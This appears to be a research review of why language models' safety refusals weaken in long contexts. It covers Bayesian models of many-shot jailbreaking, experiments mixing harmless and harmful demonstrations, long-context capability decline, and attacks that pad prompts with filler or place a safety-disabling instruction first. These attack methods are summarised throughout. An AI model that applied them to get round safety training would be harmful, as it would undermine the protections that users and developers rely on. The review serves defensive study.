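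Another assumption, which an appendix to the paper relaxes, is that the evidence per sentence never falls below $\beta$. If the evidence from the $n$th sentence shrinks as $n^{-\eta}$, with $\eta$ below 1, the total still grows without limit, so the attack succeeds but needs more sentences. The square-root case above corresponds to $\eta = 0.5$. If $\eta$ is greater than 1, the total approaches a finite limit, and a model with low enough prior odds would be safe at any length.

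The size of the numbers is also uncertain, because nobody knows how to extract the components from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins, which were copies of Llama models fine-tuned on statements that express bad behavior, such as disagreeableness. They estimated between 5 and 20 nats per sentence, at least ten times the rate in the worked example. About three sentences from a stand-in were enough to make Llama 2 13B Chat show the bad behavior. Claude 2.0 often answered malicious requests only after dozens of full examples, so estimates from statements about personality probably do not apply to instructions for a crime.

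The same experiments suggested that safety training could partly undermine itself by making each example in the context stronger evidence for unsafe behavior. The estimated evidence per sentence was about five times as high for the safety-trained model as for the pretrained one. For example, if training lowers the prior odds of unsafe behavior from one in a million to one in a billion, but raises the evidence per example from 0.5 to 2.5 nats, the number of examples needed falls from 28 to 9. Wolf and colleagues present this effect as a conjecture, and their measurements on stand-ins are too indirect to confirm it or rule it out.

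### A formula tested on real models

A formula from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, comes closer to real behavior because it lets evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. It also covers activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward a trait. The log odds that the model adopts the trait are

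$$\log \text{odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}.$$

- $n$ is the number of examples that show the trait.
- $b$ is the log prior odds. Safety training should make it more negative.
- $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ how quickly further examples lose value. With $\alpha = 0$, every example counts equally. With $\alpha = 0.5$, evidence grows with the square root of $n$.
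- $m$ is the strength of the steering, which is zero in ordinary use, and $a$ is its effect per unit. This $a$ is unrelated to the exponent in the power law of Anil and colleagues.

The switch to the new behavior comes where the log odds reach zero:

$$n^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $m = 0$, $b = -13.8$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives 764 examples, as in the earlier calculation. The exponent in the evidence term comes from the power law. If the surprise at each new example falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, the sum over all examples grows as $n^{1-\alpha}$. Bigelow and colleagues adapted this step from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), a study of small models trained on artificial tasks.

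The researchers tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave Llama 3.1 8B between 0 and 128 examples at 33 steering strengths, fitted the four constants ($a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$) to some of the steering strengths, and predicted the model's answers at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the switching point $n^*$. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the switching-point correlations were 0.91 and 0.97. The formula fitted Llama 3.1 70B equally well, and that model adopted the personas after only a few examples, which agrees with the earlier finding that larger Claude models learned faster.

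These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants. But the test held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths, so it does not show that the formula can use results from 128 examples to predict behavior at 1,000. The formula also describes averages over many prompts and a choice between only two behaviors. The experiments did not cover harmful requests, which a model can answer in many ways, including with partial help.

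### Whether training changes only the starting odds

Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised the intercept of the power law and left the exponent almost unchanged. In the Bayesian account, this could mean that training lowered the prior odds but did not change how much the model learned from each example. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested this interpretation with a formula that has separate terms for the prior probability of a task, the probability of an example under each task and the speed of learning.

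Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian scaling law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training. The trained version had lower prior probabilities for harmful answers and for three unpleasant personalities. But with enough examples, the fitted probability of the harmful task rose to its maximum. They conclude that the training changed the prior probabilities the model assigned to tasks, but not what it had learned about the harmful task.

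In their experiments on small artificial models, supervised fine-tuning on one of five sources of text eventually moved nearly all the prior probability to that source. Direct preference optimization changed the prior but also lowered the probability of typical text from every source, even the one it was meant to favor, and the formula fitted worse as training went on.

The formula's success is also only weak evidence that models are Bayesian. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the simple power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models learn by Bayesian inference. However, the Bayesian formula did best on the artificial data when they fitted it to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, which is closer to what a developer would want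 from it.

In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a similar but less formal account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. This refinement could change how the Assistant behaves, not just make it more likely to appear. Anthropic is unsure whether later training also gives the model goals that belong to none of the characters. Either change would go beyond the shrinking weight described in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

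### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

All these theories leave open what the model infers from a harmful example. It could be that the assistant complies with every request, or more narrowly that it complies with harmful ones. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing harmful exchanges with harmless ones in which the assistant was simply helpful. They compared three hypotheses:

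- Only the total number of compliant examples matters, so harmless and harmful ones are interchangeable.
- Only the number of harmful examples matters.
- Both numbers matter, and harmless examples either add to the effect of the harmful ones or weaken it.

Dai and Patel gave four open models up to 128 examples as earlier turns of a conversation, followed by one of 1,404 harmful queries. Each query appeared with two different random selections of examples. A separate model judged whether each response was a refusal. Dai and Patel counted all other responses as compliance, so their compliance rates may include some useless answers. With no examples, the models complied with between 10.3% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 33.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) of the queries.

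The first hypothesis failed. With the total number of examples fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B generally complied more as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance barely changed, although small differences were detectable in the longer prompts.

To decide between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones before them. They regressed the log odds of compliance on the logarithms of both counts. The last column below converts their coefficients into the effect of adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt that had none.

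| Model | Coefficient for harmless examples | Odds of complying multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | -0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, final version | -0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning only | +0.092 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after preference training | -0.011 (not significant) | 0.96 |

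In Llama and Gemma, harmless examples protected against harmful ones. Llama's rate of compliance with harmful queries was 10.5 percentage points lower with 64 examples, 16 of them harmful, than with none. These prompts were much longer than the bare query, so length alone did not make the model less safe here. The trends were the same when the harmless requests sounded alarming or were harmless rewrites of the harmful ones, which makes topic and style unlikely explanations.

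This supports the idea that a model infers something fairly specific about the assistant. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce a helpful and harmless persona. In Bayesian terms, an ordinary exchange about cooking is less likely in a text full of harmful answers than in a normal conversation, so it is evidence against the harmful kind of text. The behavior of OLMo's final version is consistent with the narrower possibility that harmless examples are not evidence either way.

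The OLMo results are harder to reconcile with the claim that training changes only the prior. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made the model more willing to answer harmful queries, as though it had learned from them to comply in general. Preference training removed this effect, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. Preference training thus appears to have changed how the examples affected the model, much as it changed more than the prior in the artificial models of Arora and colleagues. These results come from checkpoints of a single model, so other training recipes may give different results.

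The results from GPT-OSS-20B do not favor any theory. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it against many-shot attacks, which could have made harmful examples uninformative. Very low prior odds of bad behavior would produce the same result in a test of this length. In the square-root example, a model that starts with odds of a million to one against bad behavior has only a 0.03% chance of it after 128 examples, but reaches even odds after 764.

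Dai and Patel also started every example answer with a fixed phrase and checked whether the models copied it. Llama began 86.9% of its refusals of harmful queries with the neutral phrase "Answer:", while Gemma almost never copied the phrase when it refused. Llama had therefore picked up the style of the examples without their compliance. Because this can happen, log-likelihoods of prepared answers are hard to interpret.

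### The effect of order

With 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples, the models complied most when the harmful ones came last, just before the query. The gap between the most and least effective orders was 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS-20B again showed almost no effect.

In the simple Bayesian calculation, the order of the examples cannot matter, because the evidence adds up to the same total in any order. Yet Xie and colleagues found that reordering four examples changed their small models' accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a more basic requirement in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after one more observation drawn from that current forecast.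 The language models they tested broke this rule, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The formulas above can still be useful approximations, but a theorem that relies on exact Bayesian updating may not apply to a real model.

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) offers a possible repair to the Bayesian account by proposing that models update much as a Bayesian would but systematically discount earlier evidence. This discounting could determine whether a long prompt can override safety training. If each example supplies 0.5 nats of evidence and loses 5% of its weight with every example that follows, the total can never exceed 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 nats, which is too little to overcome odds of a million to one. If examples lose only 2%, the limit is 25 nats, and about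 40 examples are enough.

However, no single rate of fading explains all the results. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples were about equally weak at the beginning and in the middle of the prompt. Steady fading would produce this only if it were so fast that examples in both positions had already lost nearly all their weight. Adding examples beyond the last few dozen should then hardly help an attacker, yet Claude 2.0 kept giving more harmful answers up to 205 examples. Both findings could be right, since the models and prompts were different, but a theory that covers them needs more than a single fixed rate of fading.

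In a rival account by Chen and colleagues, harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning while the model reads the prompt. Each example moves the model's internal representation of the final request further from the region associated with refusal. This account might explain more naturally why recent examples have an advantage, since later updates in real fine-tuning can undo earlier ones. It may also describe the same process as the Bayesian formula in different terms. Bigelow and colleagues found that giving examples and shifting the model's activations directly have additive effects on the log odds, as one would expect if examples move the activations in a similar direction.

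## How general ability declines in long inputs

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to notice it, recall the rule that covers it and apply that rule. Long inputs make models worse at similar steps in harmless tasks, such as finding a fact in a document and reasoning from it. A model that answers a harmful request after 100,000 tokens may therefore have failed at one of these steps because of the same general decline.

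The comparison fits rules in a system prompt best, because the model has to find them in the text. But a refusal learned in training also requires the model to recognize the request as harmful, which may require connecting facts from different parts of a long text.

### How the tests work

The simplest long-context test is called a needle in a haystack. The tester plants one sentence in a long, unrelated text, asks the model a question about it, and repeats this at different depths and lengths. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) calls the test a poor proxy for real tasks, partly because a planted sentence is easy to find when it is unrelated to the text around it. The paper's benchmark instead uses pairs of nearly identical claims about a book, written by people who had read it.

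Other tests require the model to keep track of many items. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between points in a network. In its "parents" questions, the model lists every point that links directly to a given one. Its breadth-first search questions are harder because the model must follow links outward from a starting point for several steps.

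### The effect of position

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions from Google searches. Models received each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They were most accurate when that passage came first or last and least accurate when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage, and 56.1% from memory with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy fell below 56.1% when the right passage was in the worst positions.

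Models with larger context windows were no better than their smaller-window versions at using inputs that fit into both. Encoder-decoder models are an older design in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another part writes. In these models, position mattered little for inputs up to the length used in training, but the U-shaped curve appeared for longer inputs.

*HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did worse with information at the start than in the middle. A system prompt is also at the start, but developers train models specifically to follow it, so results on trivia questions may not apply to it.

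Training can reduce models' difficulty in using information from the middle of a long input. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes this difficulty to long-context training that doesn't sufficiently teach models that important information can appear anywhere. In the paper, fine-tuning Mistral 7B on questions that depended on short segments within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens greatly reduced the problem.

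In an ordinary chat, the user's latest request comes at the end, where models find information most easily. Position could matter more when the harmful part of a request is inside a long document. But experiments that split requests into scattered pieces, covered in a later section, showed no such effect.

### The effect of length alone

In many tests, the question shares words with the planted sentence, so a model can succeed by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this overlap. One planted sentence places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To identify the sentence as relevant, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

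In a test of 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short contexts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 of the models fell below half their short-context scores. On questions that required two steps of association, the length of the text affected accuracy more than the position of the relevant sentence.

The type of test can matter as much as the length. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000 on NoLiMa, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on document questions from the RULER benchmark. The paper's remedy, which adjusts how the model represents position, raised the NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the model still lost about half its accuracy between the two lengths.

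A model could fail these tests because it does not find the right sentence or because it cannot use what it finds. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They split short problems into the information needed and the question, then put irrelevant essays between them. In a separate run, they had the model recite the problem word for word to check whether it could still find everything. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same number as without the essays, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

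The team then removed possible causes one at a time:

- They replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract the model. Accuracy usually fell less than with essays, but it still fell on every task.
- They moved the blanks to the beginning, so that the information came right before the question. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B.
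- They masked the padding, so that the model could not attend to it at all. Compared with the original short problem, the only change was a larger distance between the information and the question.

Accuracy fell even with masked padding:

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
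| School math problems | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing Python functions | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Du and colleagues connect these losses to earlier findings that models learn a bias from the distribution of positions in their training data. This failure of length generalization could in principle affect refusals too, but the masking results may overstate it. Llama lost 50 points on the Python task with masked padding and only about 19 with visible blanks, though masking should have made the task easier. The gap that masking leaves in the input is unfamiliar to the model and may itself lower scores.

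Larger commercial models were much less affected. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost 7 points on the math problems and 1 on multiple choice. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the math problems. The paper's figures for Claude are unreliable because its rows for two of the four tasks are identical.

Removing the long text restored most of the lost accuracy. When Mistral first recited the relevant information and then solved the math problem from that recitation alone, its accuracy at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

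*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes the main difficulty to finding the relevant information rather than reading it. It extends NoLiMa to inputs of up to one million characters and requires models to cite the planted sentence as well as answer the question. This need not conflict with the paper by Du and colleagues, who made the information as easy to find as possible, while NoLiMa makes it hard to find.

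### Instructions given over several turns

Even a short conversation can reduce accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) divided complete instructions into small pieces for six kinds of task, including code, database queries and math. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The team ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models.

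Models performed an average of 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it complete in one message. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on database queries, for example, fell from 97.3 to 43.8. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause a large drop. Reasoning models did no better than others.

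The tasks used fewer than 20,000 tokens, and most fit within 8,000, so the study mainly measures the effects of multiple turns and incomplete instructions rather than length.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times to distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, so the models could often still do the task but did it much less consistently. They tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on their own wrong answers. Repeating all earlier pieces at each turn recovered only part of the loss.

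Newer models have the same problem. In a 2026 retest, models from GPT-5 onward showed a 33% drop, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. The improvement from the original 39% may be smaller than it looks. The Decoder describes the new drop as relative to the pieces combined in a single message, whereas the original was relative to the unaltered instruction. Against the combined pieces, the older models' drop was about 36%.

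### Scores of the leading models in 2026

The best models have improved quickly on inputs of up to a million tokens. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) judged Claude Opus 4.6 the only model still highly reliable at that length. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got nearly everything right on the eight-needle test, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Agentpedia lists GraphWalks scores for Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, taken from Anthropic's system card. Mythos 5 belongs to the same model class as Claude Fable 5. The scores are F1 scores, which penalize both missing and wrong items.

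| Test | Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score on the longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000 to one million) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000 tokens) | 79.4 (one million) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (one million) |

On the easier "parents" questions at one million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.3. The best models can thus find the right item in a very long input almost every time, but they still lose accuracy when they have to follow a chain of links through it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released updated models, which may do better.

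Even the "shorter" inputs in the table are longer than most novels, so the scores don't show any decline that happens at lower lengths. In Du and colleagues' experiments, much of the loss occurred within the first 7,000 tokens. The scores also don't measure performance in long agent sessions where the model works from a shortened record. OpenAI says its models have historically summarized their work during long coding sessions, and Anthropic says Fable 5 improves its results by using its own notes.

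### From test scores to refusals

A fall in these scores makes some safety failures more plausible. A model that can't connect an opera house with Dresden at 32,000 tokens might also miss a harmful purpose that is clear only from combining two facts far apart in the input. A model that overlooks a planted sentence might also overlook a restriction in a system prompt.

The scores are much weaker evidence of how a model will handle an openly harmful request in the last message. Recognizing such a request is probably closer to the easy tasks, on which GPT-4o's scores did not drop with 30,000 blanks, so a model could do badly on GraphWalks and still refuse every request of this kind.

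Even if a model gets worse at recognizing harmful requests in long contexts, harmful help may not become more common, because the model may also get worse at answering them. Suppose a model refuses every request it recognizes as harmful. In a short context, it recognizes 99% of harmful requests and can competently answer 90% of those it misses, so it gives harmful help in 0.9% of cases. If a long context lowers recognition to 95% and competence to 50%, the rate rises to 2.5%. If competence instead falls to 10%, the rate drops to 0.5%, although the model misses five times as many harmful requests as in the short context. This second case can't be ruled out, since ability also fell in the padded agent tasks of *When Refusals Fail*.

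Laban and colleagues found that models' answers became inconsistent between attempts when the models had to assemble a solution from several messages. If refusals became as inconsistent, an attacker could retry a request until one attempt worked, a risk that an average refusal rate can hide. However, the study did not test harmful requests, and its results may not apply to refusals, which don't require the model to assemble a solution.

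High scores do not imply safety either, because a model that uses its whole context well may also learn more from the harmful examples in a many-shot prompt.

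## Experiments that add only filler text

Adding filler text comes close to changing context length alone, because filler gives a model nothing to imitate. Conversations with a persistent attacker also change the content. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), safe responses fell to about 45% by depth 11, but by then the context also held harmful requests and the model's own concessions. If refusals weaken after a long run of essays or random words, earlier harmful content cannot be the reason. The Bayesian theories predict that such filler will not change refusals. Results so far are mixed, partly because most experiments changed something besides length.

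### Filler before a harmful question

The widest range of fillers appears in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, in which Kim, Lee and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt consisted of an opening instruction, a long middle part and one of 50 clearly harmful questions. The team kept only questions that models had refused without any added context. GPT-4o judged the answers. The middle part contained one of these materials:

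- harmful questions with compliant answers, in sets of 128, 512 or 2,048 examples that each filled about 128,000 tokens
- harmless questions and answers from a public dataset
- a single exchange, harmful or harmless, repeated hundreds of times
- essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham
- Lorem Ipsum (meaningless text made of scrambled Latin), either as prose or arranged as questions and answers

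The three sets of harmful examples help separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of text length. At the full 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers to 88% of the questions after 128 long examples, 85% after 512 medium ones and 80% after 2,048 short ones. A sixteenfold increase in the number of examples therefore changed the rate by only eight percentage points. The topic of the examples had no consistent effect either, and mixing topics did not reliably work better than using one. Anil and colleagues had found that variety helped the attack. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they used public datasets, while the earlier team generated new examples.

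They conclude that context length is the main factor in whether the attack succeeds. Their detailed results for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the most affected models, support only part of this:

| Material before the question | Little or none | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 3.1% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 84.8% |
| Harmless exchanges | 3.0% | 44.5% | 1.0% | 0% | 33.1% |
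| One harmless exchange, repeated | 3.2% | 68.4% | 32.4% | 21.2% | 84.5% |
| Lorem Ipsum as exchanges | 2.5% | 47.0% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% |
| Lorem Ipsum as prose | 2.3% | 56.0% | 28.0% | 29.3% | 95.3% |
| Essays | 2.7% | 91.3% | 46.7% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

The attack success rate did not rise steadily with length for any of these materials. With harmless filler, it was high at 8,000 tokens, much lower at 64,000, and in most cases jumped again at 128,000. Content also mattered. At 128,000 tokens, the rate ranged from 15% after essays to 95% after Latin nonsense. Harmful content was unnecessary, since every harmless filler worked far better than the harmful examples at 8,000 tokens.

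Other models behaved differently. Essays raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers to 44% at 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the rate was at most about 5% with any of these materials. Qwen2.5 7B reached 68% after 128,000 tokens of essays but only 18% after the same amount of Latin prose, whereas Llama 70B gave more harmful answers after Latin prose than after essays. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only commercial model in the study, ran with its safety filters switched off. Essays raised its rate from 16% to a peak of 49%, but the rate was below 1% at the greatest length tested.

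With 50 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The team ran each test five times with the examples in a different order, but this does not enlarge the sample of questions. The team also chose questions that models had refused, so the rates start near zero and have little room to fall. Any change to the prompt that made refusals more erratic would therefore be likely to produce some apparent loss of safety.

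The judging may have added to the measured effect. The prompt for GPT-4o, the judge, described the questions as almost always harmful and agreement as a strong sign of a harmful answer, so a response that agreed and then became nonsense could have counted as harmful. GPT-4o was 96% accurate on 500 question-and-answer pairs from public datasets, but those may not resemble what a model writes after 128,000 tokens of Latin. The experiments also did not include harmless questions at the same context lengths, which would have shown whether the models were still working normally.

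### The malicious opening instruction

A more serious limitation of the results in the table is that every prompt began with an instruction that the model's safety rules no longer applied. The experiment therefore measured how filler affects a jailbreak already in the prompt.

Kim and colleagues also tried an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, but only with harmful examples:

| Model, with an ordinary instruction | 64 harmful examples (16,000 tokens) | 256 examples (64,000 tokens) | 512 examples (128,000 tokens) |
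|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the malicious instruction, the early peak disappeared. All six models resisted almost completely up to 16,000 tokens, and most did so up to 64,000. Two then failed on most questions at 128,000.

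A sudden failure at that point suggests a problem near the end of the context window, and these prompts nearly filled Llama 3.1's window. For Qwen, the researchers used a method that stretches the model's representation of position, which may have had side effects. If the problem occurs only near the end of the window, a developer could avoid it by accepting only shorter inputs, but that would not help against a gradual decline.

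The paper has no results for harmless filler with an ordinary instruction, the case closest to a user who pastes in a long document and then asks something harmful, so its figures for essays and Latin can't be applied to that situation.

The malicious instruction might also explain why longer filler so often reduced the success rate. It came at the beginning, so each added token moved it further from the question. A model that follows distant instructions less reliably would become less likely to follow this one and would go back to refusing as trained. Kim and colleagues connect the decline to earlier findings that models use long inputs poorly, but they did not test the explanation by moving the instruction.

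They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training. The base model was more vulnerable after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as one would expect from in-context learning. Training reversed this, making the model more resistant after harmful examples and less resistant after harmless ones. Meta had trained Llama 3 to stay safe after unsafe demonstrations, and that training may have been too specific to protect the model when the preceding text was harmless.

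In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) raised attack success on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models by adding harmless, model-written text to HarmBench requests. Attack success depended on where the request appeared in the text, so the result does not isolate the effect of length either.

### Agents with padded tasks

*When Refusals Fail*, by Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, examines agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that simulates tools such as web search and posting on social media. To make sure the models could do the tasks, the team used the easiest version of each, with detailed steps and a hint about which tool to use first.

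The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia and textbook passages related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. They placed it either between the system prompt and the task or after the task. The main results are for random tokens after the task:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Scores on harmless tasks |
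|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

The size of Grok's change is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In the abstract, refusals fall from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens. In the results section, they fall by half at that length, which would leave about 40%.

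Neither figure would show that Grok had become more dangerous, because the drop in refusals may be part of a general breakdown in its performance. At 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, and its score on harmful tasks had collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are equally hard to interpret. An agent given 200,000 random tokens after its task might reply that it cannot help because it has lost track of the task, and a judge could mistake this for a refusal on safety grounds. But refusals did not simply increase as the model became less capable, since it refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 even though its ability had continued to decline.

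DeepSeek-V3.1 is a better test because it could still do most of the harmless tasks. As padding grew to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and scored somewhat higher on the harmful tasks. This would be expected if length weakened refusals while leaving ability mostly intact, but the change was small and did not continue beyond that length. GPT-5 showed no such weakening over a longer range.

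The type of padding also mattered: GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks with fiction, followed by the related passages, random tokens and other tasks. Length alone cannot explain these differences, since the number of tokens was the same. However, the scores measure how well the model completed harmful tasks, so a higher score may mean only that coherent prose confused the model less than random tokens did.

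An overall refusal rate also does not show when an agent refuses. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came after the agent had used at least one tool. Longer padding increased this share, especially for Grok. For example, an agent might gather information for a fraud and then refuse to send the final message. Such a run counts as a refusal even though the agent has done some of the harmful work.

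The researchers reached three of the four models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies. Safety filters at those companies may have caused some of the refusals. GPT-4.1-nano itself judged refusals for every model except GPT-5. The team chose it to save money, after it agreed closely with GPT-4o on a sample.

### LongSafety and LongSafetyBench

Two benchmarks with similar names test safety in long contexts, but neither was built mainly to isolate length.

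For *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected web documents on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and discrimination, and paired each with an instruction meant to provoke an unsafe answer. The 1,543 contexts average 5,424 words, or about 7,000 tokens. All 16 models gave safe answers less often with the document than with the instruction alone. With the document, only the two Claude 3.5 models answered safely more than 55% of the time.

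Part of this fall comes from the way the benchmark counts. With a document, a model had to answer safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. With the instruction alone, it had to answer safely only once. A model that answered 74% of such requests safely, independently each time, would pass both tests only 55% of the time even if the document had no effect. The last column below makes this calculation for several models:

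| Model | Safe with instruction alone | Safe in both positions with document | Two independent answers, no effect of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
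| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |

Two answers to the same request are usually more alike than this assumes, so the right comparison is somewhere between the first and last columns. The drops for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are far too large to be explained by the counting, but it could account for most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Lu and colleagues then used 400 of the instructions to compare types of context. They tested four Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models with no context, random words, an unrelated document and the original document, keeping the last three equally long. All four models were least safe with the original document, and random words had about the same effect as an unrelated document. Relevance made a large difference for the GPT-4o models, while the Llama models gave fairly similar results with all three kinds of text.

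If the Llama models' large drops in safety also occurred in this smaller sample, random words must have caused much of the decline. This is probably the best evidence that filler can weaken safety without a malicious instruction. Malfunction is a less convincing explanation here than in the agent tests, because a confused answer would usually count as safe. But the models are old, the texts were short by current standards, and if the team used the same counting rule, the difference in counting still affects the safety rates.

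A further test used 200 cases with contexts of more than 8,000 words. The team ranked the paragraphs by relevance and built contexts of different lengths, starting with the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words of relevant text and then hardly changed. Length seems to have mattered more for the Llama models, although the longer contexts also contained more text about the harmful subject.

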